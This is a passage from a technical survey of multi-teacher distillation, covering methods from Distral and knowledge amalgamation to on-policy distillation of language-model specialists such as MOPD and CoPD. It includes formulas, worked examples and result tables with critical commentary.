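Distral's shared policy does not receive a task label, so it can only average the tasks where they conflict. This makes it different from the combined model that policy distillation produces. *Exploiting Hierarchy for Learning and Transfer in KL-regularized RL* (Tirumala, Noh and colleagues, 2019) explains why withholding information is useful. A shared policy with full information and enough capacity would do best by copying each task policy exactly. The penalty would then be zero, and the tasks would not share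 anything learned.

Galashov, Jayakumar and colleagues used this deliberately in *Information asymmetry in KL-regularized RL* (2019). In simulated robots, their "default policy" received the positions of the robot's joints but not its goal, so it could learn how to walk but not where to go. A four-legged robot's policy stayed close to the default while the robot walked between targets. The KL divergence between the two policies rose sharply near each target, where the robot had to stop and turn.

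The default policy considerably sped up learning for four-legged and humanoid robots on tasks that gave rewards only for reaching a goal. It helped little with simple bodies or with tasks that gave rewards along the way. In one comparison, penalizing a robot's policy for differing from the default worked better than penalizing it for differing from an older copy of itself. A default learned on one task could also speed up learning on another.

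Teh and colleagues tested the shared policy by itself in the mazes. The two-column versions scored best, and the versions without an entropy bonus beat those with one, probably because the bonus lets the task policies move further from the shared policy. But Le and Ta treat the shared policy as something to discard after training. Their own method has no shared policy and instead adds a reward for producing rollouts similar to those of another, randomly chosen task. A developer who wants one model for every task therefore needs another step after Distral, or a different way of tying the specialists together.

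### Restarting the specialists from one policy

Ghosh, Singh and colleagues (2017) changed the method in *Divide-and-Conquer Reinforcement Learning* so that it ends with a single usable policy. They divided the starting positions of a simulated robot task into four groups and trained a specialist on each. They applied the KL penalty between every pair of specialists instead of between each specialist and a shared policy. Every 50 or 100 rounds of training, they distilled the specialists into one policy, then restarted them all from that policy.

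They also ran an adapted version of Distral and two partial versions of their own method. The table gives average rewards over five runs, and each task has a different reward scale.

| Task | Distral, no restarts | Restarts, no penalty | Restarts, penalty towards shared policy | Restarts, penalty between specialists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picking up a block | 23.0 | 16.9 | 37.2 | 55.3 |
| Throwing a block at a target | 31.4 | 32.3 | 31.8 | 41.3 |
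| Catching a ball | 36.9 | 40.2 | 46.6 | 48.9 |
| Walking to a point | 137.5 | 138.8 | 138.6 | 146.3 |
| Climbing stairs | 616 | 1,087 | 1,018 | 1,138 |

Restarts made a large difference in picking, catching and climbing. Ghosh and colleagues explain that without them, Distral's specialists could get stuck in a poor habit, such as gripping the ball at an awkward angle. With restarts, the penalty towards a shared policy clearly helped only in picking, though it may also have helped in catching. The penalty between pairs of specialists did best on every task, but the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of specialists. The developers of a rival method adapted Distral for these tests and ran it on tasks it was not designed for, so the results are better evidence for restarts than against Distral.

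After the final distillation, the single policy scored almost as well as the specialists, with 55.3 against their 56.6 at picking and 48.9 against their 50.2 at catching. It did not need an input identifying which specialist to imitate, because the position of the block or ball was enough to determine the right action.

*Decoupling Exploration from Optimization in RLVR* (2026) describes a similar cycle for language models. Several copies of a model explore in parallel, a student trains on their filtered rollouts, and that student becomes the starting point for the next round. However, the copies all work on the same kind of task, so the cycle does not combine specialists.

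### The KL penalty in language models

Developers of language models often use a penalty much like Distral's in reinforcement learning. The model loses reward for moving away from a reference model, usually a frozen copy of itself from before this stage of training. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) shows that the best policy is then

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,\exp\big(r(y)/b\big)$$

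where $y$ is a complete text, $r(y)$ its reward and $b$ the strength of the penalty. This is Distral's task step with $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 1/b$, applied to whole texts instead of single actions. The formula is the same whether the reward comes from human preferences or from an automatic check, as *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) points out.

But a frozen reference is not updated as the specialists learn. If several specialists start from the same checkpoint and train with this penalty, they all stay fairly close to the checkpoint, but they don't learn anything from each other.

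### Language-model specialists that teach each other

*Co-Evolving Policy Distillation* (Gu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) is the closest recent counterpart to Distral. Its method, CoPD, starts with identical copies of a model and assigns each copy one kind of task. The copies alternate between training by reinforcement learning and teaching one another by on-policy distillation. In the teaching phase, the image copy writes rollouts for text problems and the text copy scores each token, and vice versa. Each copy also continues its own reinforcement learning during this phase. Finally, CoPD merges the copies' weights into one model.

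Alternating is meant to keep the copies similar enough to learn from each other. Gu and colleagues measured overlap, the share of one model's most likely next tokens that are also among the other's most likely. Overlap fell steadily when the specialists trained apart, but in CoPD it recovered during each teaching phase and never dropped below 0.90. The best results came from 1.5 steps of reinforcement learning for each step of teaching.

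The team used Qwen3-VL-4B, a four-billion-parameter model that accepts images and text, and tested it on seven sets of image problems and five sets of text problems. The table gives average accuracy in per cent.

| Model | Image problems | Text problems | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 54.00 | 55.78 | 54.74 |
| Image specialist | 55.76 | 55.51 | 55.65 |
| Text specialist | 54.88 | 57.89 | 56.13 |
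| Joint reinforcement learning | 55.69 | 55.48 | 55.60 |
| Distilled afterwards, image specialist as teacher | 55.99 | 56.23 | 56.09 |
| Distilled afterwards, text specialist as teacher | 56.44 | 56.09 | 56.29 |
| CoPD | 56.97 | 58.76 | 57.71 |

CoPD beat both specialists in their own fields. The final merge was not the main cause, since the text copy alone averaged 57.24 and the image copy 56.94, both above the models distilled after the specialists had finished training. With video added as a third kind of task, CoPD averaged 58.12, compared with 56.99 for MOPD and 56.79 for joint training, although joint training did slightly better on video.

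These gains are small, they come from a single small model, and some of the tests are noisy. On HMMT 2025, a mathematics competition, CoPD scored 30.83% in the experiment with two copies, and the text specialist scored 27.50%. But the video specialist, which had not trained on the text problems, also scored 30.83%. The gains are a good reason to test the idea on larger models, but they do not establish that tied training is generally better than MOPD.

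CoPD and Distral also lose much of the convenience of separate training, because all the specialists have to train at the same time. By the time a test reveals an unwanted behavior in one specialist, the others may already have learned from that specialist.

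## Knowledge amalgamation: teachers with different outputs or designs

Distral and CoPD compare the probabilities that two models give to the same actions or tokens. This comparison is impossible if one teacher sorts photographs into 60 dog breeds and another into 60 different breeds, or if one teacher names objects and another draws their outlines. Developers face this problem when they try to combine models published by others. Such models often differ in architecture (the type and arrangement of a network's layers), and the labelled data used to train them may be private.

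Shen, Wang and colleagues (2018) named the task knowledge amalgamation in *Amalgamating Knowledge towards Comprehensive Classification*. The developer starts with several trained classifiers, the teachers, that recognise different classes. The developer then trains one student to recognise all the classes, using unlabelled images and the teachers' outputs. In their example, one teacher distinguishes sedans from SUVs, another distinguishes pickups from vans, and the student must distinguish all four. The student should also be smaller than the teachers combined.

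### Teachers of one architecture

Shen and colleagues assumed that all the teachers have the same architecture, so that their layers correspond. Their method passes an unlabelled image through two teachers and joins the features from the same layer of each. A small network compresses the joined features and learns to rebuild the originals from the compressed version, so that little of the teachers' information is lost. The student learns to produce the compressed features at the same layer.

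Each student layer first learns separately to produce its target from the previous layer's target. Small errors build up from layer to layer, so the whole student is then trained together to match the teachers' logits for all the classes, joined into one list.

The team used four image collections, covering 120 dog breeds, 200 bird species, 100 aircraft variants and 196 car types. They randomly split each collection's classes in half and trained one teacher on each half. The table shows percentage accuracy over all the classes.

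| Method | Dogs | Birds | Aircraft | Cars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both teachers, highest score wins | 43.5 | 41.4 | 47.1 | 37.8 |
| Student trained only on the stacked scores | 10.4 | 30.0 | 39.9 | 17.0 |
| Student trained with the full method | 45.3 | 42.6 | 49.4 | 40.6 |

The full method also finishes by training the student to match the stacked scores, so that target alone can't explain the poor results in the second row. Training the layers one by one mainly gave the student a better starting point.

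When the student had to choose only among the classes in one half, it beat that half's teacher in seven of eight cases, by 0.2 to 1.1 points. On dogs, it scored 61.5% and 59.6% on the two halves, against the teachers' 60.8% and 58.5%. When it had to choose among all 120 breeds, it scored only 45.3%. It chose a breed from the wrong half for about a quarter of the photographs that it classified correctly when limited to the right half. More options make classification harder for any model, but this student was also at a disadvantage because neither teacher had been trained to distinguish breeds in one half from breeds in the other.

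### Common feature learning

Layers do not correspond if the teachers have different architectures. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Knowledge Amalgamation from Heterogeneous Networks by Common Feature Learning*, therefore used only the final features of each network, and had the student imitate them in a space that all the networks share. Training works as follows:

1. The frozen teachers and the student process the same unlabelled images, and each produces its final features.
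2. An adaptation layer converts these features to a common size of 256 channels. Each network has its own adaptation layer.
3. A small network called the shared extractor converts the result to 128 channels. It applies the same parameters to the features of every teacher and of the student, and its output is the common feature space.
4. The student learns to make its features in this space resemble those of each teacher.
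5. Another part of the network rebuilds each teacher's original features from the common space, and training penalises the errors. Otherwise the extractor could make the features match by discarding whatever distinguishes them.
6. The student also learns to match the teachers' stacked scores.

The fourth step needs a measure of resemblance. Luo and colleagues used the maximum mean discrepancy, which compares two sets of features as wholes:

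$$\text{MMD} = \lVert m_T - m_S \rVert^2$$

Here $m_T$ is the average of $\phi(x)$ over all of a teacher's features $x$ in the common space, and $m_S$ is the same average over the student's features. The function $\phi$ maps each feature into a space with more dimensions, where the averages also reflect how the features spread out. The student therefore doesn't have to reproduce a teacher's features one by one. With $L_M$ for the sum of these discrepancies over all the teachers, $L_R$ for the rebuilding error and $L_C$ for the mismatch in scores, the full loss is

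$$L = \alpha L_C + (1-\alpha)(L_M + L_R)$$

where $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, sets the balance.

In the first test, the teachers were two image networks, an 18-layer ResNet-18 and a 34-layer ResNet-34, and the student was another ResNet-34. Each teacher trained from scratch on half of the classes in an image collection. Caltech 101 is a collection of images of everyday objects.

| Model | Dogs | Caltech 101 |
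|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 teacher, first half | 45.09 | 71.69 |
| ResNet-34 teacher, second half | 50.65 | 75.36 |
| Both teachers, highest score wins | 37.90 | 65.99 |
| Student trained only on the stacked scores | 48.31 | 73.15 |
| ResNet-34 trained on the true labels | 53.03 | 72.53 |
| Common feature learning | 53.80 | 73.69 |

The student outperformed both teachers on the dog dataset, but on Caltech 101 it scored 1.67 points below the stronger teacher, although Luo and colleagues write that it outperformed both. It beat the network with access to the true labels on both datasets, but only by about a point, and the paper gives no spread over repeated runs.

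A second test combined up to four teachers, each trained on a whole collection. The student was a ResNet-50.

| | Dogs | Birds | Aircraft | Cars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher's architecture | ResNet-50 | ResNet-18 | ResNet-18 | ResNet-34 |
| Teacher's accuracy | 87.1 | 75.6 | 73.2 | 82.9 |
| Student of two teachers | 84.3 | 78.9 | – | – |
| Student of three teachers | 83.1 | 77.7 | 79.0 | – |
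| Student of four teachers | 82.5 | 77.5 | 78.3 | 84.2 |

The student beat the three smaller teachers but lost to the one of its own size. Its accuracy on dogs also fell each time a teacher was added. The student's larger network may explain its wins over the smaller teachers as much as any exchange of knowledge between tasks does.

Common feature learning also worked for deciding whether two face photographs show the same person. Two teachers that had each learned 3,000 identities scored 97.43% and 97.80% on LFW, a standard test, and the student scored 98.10%. The unlabelled images need not be the ones the teachers trained on. A student trained on photographs from a different collection did equally well on LFW, but scored more than a point lower on a test that pairs frontal views with profiles.

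Adding the common space beat stacked scores alone in each of 16 combinations of teachers and students on the dog collection, with teachers pretrained on a large general image collection, but by only 0.1 to 1.8 points. When Luo and colleagues removed the shared extractor, replaced the discrepancy measure with a simpler one, or did both, the student did worse than with stacked scores alone. When the teachers share an architecture, the method performs about as well as that of Shen and colleagues, better on birds and cars and worse on dogs and aircraft. Its main advantage is that it works with teachers of any architecture.

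### Students for chosen tasks

A user may want a student that performs only some of the teachers' tasks. *Amalgamating Filtered Knowledge* (2019) filters the features first for each teacher and then for each chosen task. In *Customizing Student Networks From Heterogeneous Teachers via Adaptive Knowledge Amalgamation*, Shen, Xue and colleagues (2019) first grouped the teachers that shared a chosen task and distilled each group into a network for that task alone. They then distilled those networks into the final student.

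For each unlabelled image, the student learned only from the most confident teacher, the one whose probabilities had the lowest entropy. In a test on photographs of celebrities, three teachers recognised a smile with 87.5% to 88.6% accuracy, and the final student reached 90.8% while also recognising three other attributes. The student had 22.1 million parameters, compared with 111.8 million for the ten original teachers combined.

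Skipping the middle stage lowered accuracy from 87.6% to 85.6% for black hair, and from 95.1% to 86.1% for blond hair. Learning from the most confident teacher mattered less, adding 0.2 to 0.4 points on three attributes. This is safe only among teachers that do the same task, because a classifier may be confident about an image of something it has never learned.

### Why stacked scores mislead

A classifier's probabilities add up to 1 over the classes it was trained on. One trained only on dogs and foxes must divide the whole probability between them, even when the photograph shows a cat. Its probability for "fox" is therefore conditional on the animal being either a dog or a fox.

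Suppose teacher A distinguishes cats from dogs and gives a photograph 0.8 for cat and 0.2 for dog. Teacher B distinguishes dogs from foxes and gives the same photograph 0.5 for each. Only teacher B's outputs compare dog with fox directly, and they rate the two equally likely. If both teachers' outputs are stacked in one list, however, fox at 0.5 looks two and a half times as likely as dog at teacher A's 0.2.

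Vongkulbhisal, Vinayavekhin and Visentini-Scarzanella (2019), in *Unifying Heterogeneous Classifiers with Distillation*, recover a joint answer from these conditional ones. Let $q(l)$ be the probability of class $l$ among all the classes, and let $\mathcal{L}_i$ be the set of classes that teacher $i$ knows. Then the teacher's output should be

$$p_i(l) = \frac{q(l)}{\sum_{k \in \mathcal{L}_i} q(k)}$$

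Dividing one class's probability by another's cancels the denominator, so each teacher determines the ratios between its own classes. Teacher A gives cat four times the probability of dog, and teacher B gives dog and fox equal probability. The probabilities of cat, dog and fox are therefore in the ratio 4:1:1, and dividing each number by their total of 6 gives the probabilities in the last row.

| | Cat | Dog | Fox |
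|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher A | 0.80 | 0.20 | – |
| Teacher B | – | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Average, with zeros in the gaps | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| Consistent joint answer | 0.67 | 0.17 | 0.17 |

The third row shows the result of ordinary distillation if the developer fills each gap with a zero. B's zero for "cat" then counts as evidence against a cat, although B has no output for cats. The error grows with the number of teachers. If only one teacher in ten has a "cat" output, the average for "cat" can't exceed 0.1, even when that teacher gives "cat" a probability of 1.

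Real teachers rarely agree on one exact set of ratios. Vongkulbhisal and colleagues therefore look for the $q$ that fits all of them best, by minimising

$$J(q) = -\sum_i \sum_{l \in \mathcal{L}_i} p_i(l)\,\log \frac{q(l)}{\sum_{k \in \mathcal{L}_i} q(k)}$$

This is the usual distillation loss, except that it rescales the student's probabilities over each teacher's classes before comparing them with that teacher's. They also tried methods that treat the teachers' outputs as a table with missing entries and fill them in.

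Their main experiment used 20 to 50 classes from ImageNet, a large photograph collection, and 10 to 20 teachers with four different architectures, each able to recognise 5 to 15 of the classes. Averaged across 50 trials with one type of student, filling the gaps with zeros gave an accuracy of 55.4%, the corrected loss gave 69.1%, and training on all the teachers' labelled data gave 72.1%. The corrected loss made up most of the difference even though many of the unlabelled images showed none of these classes.

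Vongkulbhisal and colleagues also tried a much simpler remedy, giving more weight to classes whose average target probability was low. This alone raised the zero-filling method to 66.3%, and combining it with the correction gave 69.3%. Much of the harm from the zeros evidently came from a general bias towards the classes that more teachers knew.

The correction can't help when the teachers have no class in common. If A classifies cats and dogs and another teacher classifies foxes and wolves, their ratios don't relate one pair to the other, so any division of the probability between the pairs fits equally well. Shen and Luo created this situation by splitting each collection into separate halves. Stacking the logits does produce an answer, but the overall level of a teacher's logits is arbitrary. Adding 5 to all of one teacher's logits leaves that teacher's own probabilities unchanged, but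 in the stacked list it makes all of that teacher's classes more probable relative to the other teacher's.

Hinton and colleagues avoided this problem in 2015 by giving each specialist an extra class for everything outside its own group. Vongkulbhisal and colleagues point out that the developer then needs many examples from outside the group when training the specialist, so the method can't be used on a model somebody else has already published.

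The correction also uses every ratio as given, even one from a teacher that never learned the animal in the image. Suppose teacher B, which never learned cats, is shown a cat and gives 0.95 to fox and 0.05 to dog because of the pointed ears. With A's answer unchanged, the ratio of cat to dog to fox becomes 4 : 1 : 19, and the joint answer is fox with a probability of 0.79, even though A identified the cat correctly.

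### Vision models with several foundation models as teachers

The largest current use of these ideas is in general-purpose vision models. *AM-RADIO* (Ranzinger, Heinrich and colleagues, 2024) distilled three such models into one. CLIP matches pictures with descriptions, DINOv2 learns features from unlabelled images, and SAM outlines objects. Their outputs have almost nothing in common, so there are no classes to reconcile. The student has one shared body and a separate output head for each teacher, trained to predict that teacher's features. The RADIO models also keep a separate summary of the whole image for each teacher (*RADSeg*, 2025).

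*AM-RADIO* claims in its abstract that the student surpasses its individual teachers. Results are more mixed for a later version, described in *C-RADIOv4 (Tech Report)* (Ranzinger, Heinrich and colleagues, 2026), which replaced the teachers with their successors SigLIP2, DINOv3 and SAM3. The larger of its two students has 631 million parameters, compared with 6.7 billion for the DINOv3 teacher.

| Test | Teacher | Teacher's score | Student's score |
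|---|---|---|---|
| Naming objects from text descriptions | SigLIP2 | 84.75 | 83.09 |
| Labelling every part of a scene | DINOv3 | 55.9 | 55.2 |
| Matching points between similar objects | DINOv3 | 58.7 | 60.6 |
| Outlining objects named in text | SAM3 | 54.1 | 44.7 |

The last test replaced SAM3's image encoder with the student and left the rest of SAM3 unchanged. The score fell only from 47.3 to 45.9 on a set of mostly natural photographs, but from 65.5 to 46.5 on sports equipment, a difference that an average over several skills would have hidden.

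Ranzinger and colleagues also describe three faults that arose because the teachers differ:

- **One teacher can dominate.** The student matches each teacher's summary of an image by the angle between the two sets of features. DINOv3's features spread about three times as widely as SigLIP2's, by the mean squared angle from their average direction, so DINOv3 produced larger losses and pulled the student towards itself. Dividing each teacher's loss by its own spread corrects this.
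- **The student copies noise.** Vision models produce fixed patterns that have nothing to do with the image, for example along its borders. The student learned these as well, and they leaked from the heads into the shared body. The team now shifts the image by a different random amount for each network, so the student can't tell where a pattern will fall.
- **The student can learn two modes.** In the first version, two teachers supplied targets at low resolution and SAM supplied them at high resolution. The student learned to change its features with the resolution, which made it unreliable in use. Training with every teacher at both resolutions solved the problem.

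The scale of the training data may also matter. *Kernel-based Unsupervised Embedding Alignment for Enhanced Visual Representation in Vision-language Models* (2025), which proposes a rival method, reports that AM-RADIO retrained on ImageNet, a much smaller dataset, did poorly on images unlike those in that dataset.

Multi-teacher distillation has also been used in medicine. The surgical model in *A generalizable foundation model for intraoperative understanding across surgical procedures* (2026) learned from two teachers with different architectures, and training sometimes left one out at random. *Pretraining Multiple Instance Learning Networks with Multi-Teacher Distillation* (2026) applies the method to very large microscope images of tissue. Most of these methods need all the teachers at the start, but *GRAFT* (2026) proposes a student that can learn from new ones later.

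### Language models with different tokenizers

Text classifiers can use much the same techniques as image classifiers. *Self-Regulated Data-Free Knowledge Amalgamation for Text Classification* (2024) combines teachers with different numbers of layers by matching blocks of layers, and accounts for each teacher's confidence. Models that write text pose a further problem because they output probabilities for tokens, and each model family has its own tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens.

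Suppose the teacher splits "unhappiness" into "un" and "happiness", while the student splits it into "unhapp" and "iness". After "un", the teacher assigns a probability to "happiness", but the student has no token that ends there and may not have "happiness" in its vocabulary. The KL formulas sum over a single list of tokens, so they can't be applied directly when the teacher and student have different lists.

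FuseLLM (2024) dealt with this by aligning the two token sequences and pairing tokens with similar spellings, which let it transfer probabilities from several models with different vocabularies into one. But tokens with similar spellings may have different roles in a text, and when a token has no close counterpart, its information is lost or transferred to the wrong token.

Universal Logit Distillation, from the same year, sorts each model's probabilities from highest to lowest and compares them rank by rank, so it doesn't need to pair tokens. This preserves how certain the teacher is, but not which tokens it favors. If the teacher gives "Paris" 0.7 and "Lyon" 0.3, and the student gives "Paris" 0.3 and "Lyon" 0.7, the loss is zero.

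Approximate Likelihood Matching, from 2025, compares stretches of text that begin and end at the same place in the teacher's and the student's tokens. If the teacher gives "un" a probability of 0.5 and then "happiness" 0.4, the whole word has a probability of 0.20. If the student's two tokens for the word have probabilities of 0.2 and 0.6, its total is 0.12, which training can raise. The comparison is approximate because a model could also produce the same letters from other tokens. It also covers only the words in the text, so the student learns the teacher's probability for "unhappiness" but not its probabilities for other words. Hinton's network learned to recognise a 3 it had never seen from such small probabilities for the alternatives.

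Specialists trained from the same checkpoint normally keep its tokenizer, so a developer can compare their whole output distributions token by token. Converting the distributions of a teacher from another model family to the student's tokenizer loses some of that detail, and using such a teacher can also make on-policy training unstable.

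## The procedure for language models, step by step

Multi-teacher on-policy distillation (MOPD) avoids mismatched tokenizers because the specialists normally start from the student's checkpoint. Ma and colleagues at Xiaomi and Peking University describe the procedure in full and compare it with the main alternatives.

### Three stages

1. **General fine-tuning.** The developer fine-tunes a pretrained model on written examples from every domain the final model should cover. All the specialists, and later the student, start from the resulting checkpoint.
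2. **Specialist training.** For each domain, a team trains a copy of the checkpoint by reinforcement learning, with whatever grading suits that domain. The developer then freezes these specialists.
3. **Distillation.** A fresh copy of the checkpoint becomes the student and trains on prompts from all the domains together.

Each training step in the third stage begins with a batch of prompts. The student generates a rollout for each prompt, and the specialist for that prompt's domain scores the rollout. To do this, the specialist computes, at every position, the probability it would have given to each possible next token. This is much faster than generating a rollout, because a model can process all the positions of a finished text at once. An update then moves the student's probabilities towards the specialist's.

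In Ma and colleagues' main experiment, each step used 2,048 prompts: 35% mathematics, 35% instruction following and 30% software engineering. The student generated one rollout per prompt. Training the specialists needed eight, because GRPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm they used, scores each rollout relative to others for the same prompt. MOPD also gives every token its own score, whereas reinforcement learning gives a whole rollout a single score, even if it is thousands of tokens long.

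### The loss and its policy-gradient form

Let $y$ be the student's rollout for a prompt $x$ from domain $d$, and $|y|$ its length in tokens. At each position, $q(v)$ is the student's probability for the next token $v$, and $p_d(v)$ is the specialist's. The loss is

$$L = \mathbb{E}_{x,y}\Big[\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_t \sum_v q(v)\,\log\frac{q(v)}{p_d(v)}\Big]$$

The inner sum is the reverse KL at position $t$. Dividing by $|y|$ gives every rollout the same weight. *Strong Starts, Simple Recipes* (Chang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) and the *Beam Model Technical Report* instead average over all the tokens in a batch, so a 10,000-token proof counts a hundred times as much as a 100-token reply.

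The inner sum covers the whole vocabulary, often more than 100,000 tokens, at every position. A cheaper method uses only the token that the student wrote. The gradient of the inner sum is

$$\sum_v q(v)\,\log\frac{q(v)}{p_d(v)}\,\nabla\log q(v) \;+\; \sum_v q(v)\,\nabla\log q(v)$$

The second part is always zero, because the student's probabilities add up to 1 whatever its parameters are. The first part is an average over tokens drawn from the student's own probabilities, and the student has already drawn one of them, $y_t$. That token therefore gives an estimate that is correct on average:

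$$\nabla L \approx -\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_t A_t\,\nabla\log q(y_t), \qquad A_t = \log p_d(y_t) - \log q(y_t)$$

This is the usual policy-gradient update from reinforcement learning, with $A_t$ as the token's advantage, so developers can reuse their reinforcement learning software and change only how it computes the advantage.

Suppose the student writes "so" while solving an equation. It gave this token a probability of 0.5, and the mathematics specialist gives it 0.1. The advantage is log 0.1 − log 0.5, or −1.61, and the update makes "so" less likely at that point. Later the student writes "substitute", which it gave a probability of 0.2 and the specialist gives 0.6. The advantage is +1.10, and the update makes "substitute" more likely. The advantage measures agreement with the specialist, not whether the final answer is right.

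This gradient leaves out the effect of an update on what the student will write next, as do many of the methods Czarnecki and colleagues examined.

Because the advantage is a logarithm, it also has no lower limit. If the specialist gives a token one chance in a million and the student gives it 0.5, the advantage is −13.1, and this one token could outweigh many others. Ma and colleagues therefore clip every advantage to between −5 and 5, so a token's influence stops growing once the two probabilities differ by a factor of about 148. NVIDIA sets a much tighter lower limit in the second of two distillation stages that *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes. In that stage, the student learns from a smoothed version of the specialist's probabilities, which keeps every advantage above about −0.22. A mix of 20% specialist and 80% student probabilities would produce this limit, since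 it would give every token at least 0.8 times the student's probability.

### Scoring more than one token

A negative advantage tells the student what to avoid but not what to write instead, as Song and Zheng point out. Suppose the student has just written that 7 × 8 is 54, and the specialist would stop to correct the mistake:

| Next token | Student | Specialist |
|---|---|---|
| so | 0.500 | 0.10 |
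| then | 0.499 | 0.10 |
| wait | 0.001 | 0.80 |

If the student writes "so", the update lowers the logit for "so" and raises the others in proportion to their current probabilities. Almost all of the increase goes to "then", which is just as bad. Before multiplication by the learning rate, the logit for "then" rises by 0.80 and that for "wait" by 0.0016. The logit for "wait" rises a lot only if the student writes "wait", which happens about once in a thousand attempts. When it does, clipping reduces the advantage from 6.68 to 5.

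Computing the reverse KL over all three tokens raises the logit for "wait" by 0.0083 every time, whether or not the student samples that token. The increase is still small because reverse KL weights each token by the student's probability of writing it. Forward KL would raise the logit by 0.80, the difference between the two models' probabilities for "wait". Comparing more tokens makes the updates steadier, but the choice of divergence matters more for a token that the student rarely writes.

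Ma and colleagues also tried a compromise, in which the specialist supplies its probabilities for only its $k$ most likely tokens. With $\mathcal{T}$ for this set, the loss at each position is

$$\sum_{v\in\mathcal{T}}\Big[q(v)\log\frac{q(v)}{p_d(v)} - q(v) + p_d(v)\Big]$$

The last two terms correct an error that the shortened list would otherwise cause. Suppose the list has only one token, to which the specialist gives a probability of 0.6. Without the correction, the loss is zero when the student also gives it 0.6, but −0.22 when the student gives it 0.22. Training would push the student away from the specialist by moving probability to tokens outside the list. With the correction, the loss is lowest at 0.6. The two terms cancel over the whole vocabulary because each model's probabilities add up to 1.

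Other developers deal with the missing tokens differently. *Micius-Flash* (2026), on a small model for engineering tasks, uses a forward KL over the teacher's 32 most likely tokens plus one category for all the others, so the student must also match the others' total probability. The *OvisOCR3 Technical Report* (2026), on a small model that reads documents, uses the student's most likely tokens and rescales each model's probabilities for them to add up to 1. In the example above, a list of the student's top two tokens would contain only "so" and "then". After rescaling, both models would give each word about one half, and the loss would be almost zero even though the specialist's most likely token was "wait". A longer list is less likely to leave out the specialist's top token.

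### Which form works best

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) argues for using the full vocabulary because single-token estimates vary widely and often make training unstable. Solar Open 2 and Beam also use the full vocabulary. *Branch and Consolidate* (2026) also computes the gradient of the divergence directly instead of turning the divergence into an advantage.

Not all experiments favour the top-$k$ form. With the same teachers and amount of data, Ma and colleagues' single-token form recovered 93.7% of the specialists' gains, while their top-$k$ form, with $k$ = 64, recovered 90.9%. They explain that the specialist and student started close together, with an average reverse KL of only about 0.04 per token. The specialist therefore also gave high probability to most of the student's tokens, so a single token was informative enough. Both forms did much worse with an outside mathematics teacher.

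OvisOCR3 found the opposite when distilling teachers with four billion parameters into a student with 0.8 billion. Top-$k$ distillation did better overall, especially at parsing documents. The paper suggests that a small student benefits from seeing how the teacher ranks several candidates. Chang and colleagues, whose student was the same size as its specialists, also got better results from comparing distributions than from single tokens. Ma and colleagues' gap of 2.8 percentage points comes from one run of each form, so it is weak evidence that single tokens are better. It does suggest that single tokens can be good enough when the specialists are close to the student.

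### The Qwen3-30B-A3B experiment

Ma and colleagues compared MOPD with joint and sequential reinforcement learning, off-policy fine-tuning, and two ways of merging weights. One merging method averages the specialists' weights, and the other, task arithmetic, adds each specialist's weight changes to the starting model. All the methods started from the same fine-tuned checkpoint.

AIME is a mathematics competition, and IFEval and IFBench test instruction following. Scores are percentages. The last column gives the recovery rate, averaged over the three domains.

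| Model | AIME 2025 | AIME 2026 | IFBench | IFEval | SWE-bench Verified | Recovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 45.4 | 54.5 | 42.7 | 84.2 | 35.8 | 0 |
| Specialist for the domain | 54.8 | 63.7 | 78.4 | 95.5 | 51.2 | 100 |
| MOPD | 51.5 | 65.3 | 77.9 | 93.8 | 50.4 | 93.7 |
| Joint reinforcement learning | 52.7 | 63.8 | 75.0 | 94.6 | 48.8 | 88.2 |
| Merging by task arithmetic | 49.4 | 64.0 | 78.2 | 95.8 | 48.8 | 85.7 |
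| Fine-tuning on specialists' rollouts | 51.6 | 63.4 | 81.0 | 93.4 | 45.8 | 82.4 |
| Sequential reinforcement learning | 48.5 | 61.9 | 77.1 | 95.8 | 47.8 | 77.5 |
| Merging by averaging | 47.8 | 59.6 | 53.7 | 88.8 | 39.6 | 32.8 |

MOPD had the highest average and the most even results, recovering between 91% and 95% of the gain in all three domains. Fine-tuning on the specialists' rollouts was far less even, recovering 101% of the gain in instruction following but only 65% in software engineering. Exposure bias may explain the weaker software result, since tasks of up to 50 rounds of interaction leave more room for it, but the experiment did not isolate the cause.

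The lead over joint reinforcement learning is less secure than the averages suggest. In mathematics, the two recovery rates were 91% and 89%. Nearly two-thirds of the overall lead comes from a 1.6-point difference on SWE-bench Verified, which may be due to chance. Ma and colleagues sampled each mathematics question 32 times but did not repeat the training runs.

They also describe MOPD as far more efficient with data. Its performance levelled off after about 25,000 rollouts in instruction following and 30,000 in software engineering, while joint training needed 150,000 to 180,000 in each domain to come close. But the MOPD figures cover only the distillation. The mathematics and instruction-following specialists had each already trained on about 175,000 rollouts, and the software specialist on 150,000. A developer without specialists would therefore generate at least as many rollouts for the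 whole MOPD pipeline as for joint training. MOPD does save rollouts for a developer who already has the specialists or wants to replace only one of them.

### The same method at 309 billion parameters

Ma and colleagues then report results for MiMo-V2-Flash, a Xiaomi model about ten times as large. Its specialists cover mathematics, programming, instruction following, software engineering and tool use. LiveCodeBench consists of programming problems, and τ²-Bench tests how well a model uses tools to serve simulated customers. The recovery rates can be calculated from the reported scores.

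| Test | Starting model | Specialist | Combined model | Recovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 89.3 | 93.9 | 94.1 | 104% |
| HMMT 2025 | 76.9 | 82.6 | 84.4 | 132% |
| LiveCodeBench | 77.5 | 82.6 | 83.2 | 112% |
| IFBench | 55.4 | 68.9 | 66.7 | 84% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 67.8 | 74.2 | 73.4 | 88% |
| τ²-Bench | 75.9 | 79.6 | 80.3 | 119% |
| τ²-Bench Telecom | 92.7 | 95.0 | 95.3 | 113% |

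The combined model matched or slightly beat its specialists on five of the seven tests. It fell short on IFBench and SWE-bench Verified, the two tests on which specialist training had gained the most. The rates above 100% come mostly from differences of less than one point, so they are weak evidence that the combined model is better than its specialists. Ma and colleagues did not run the alternative methods at this scale, so the results show that MOPD works on a large commercial model, but not that joint training would have done worse.

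### Running many teachers at once

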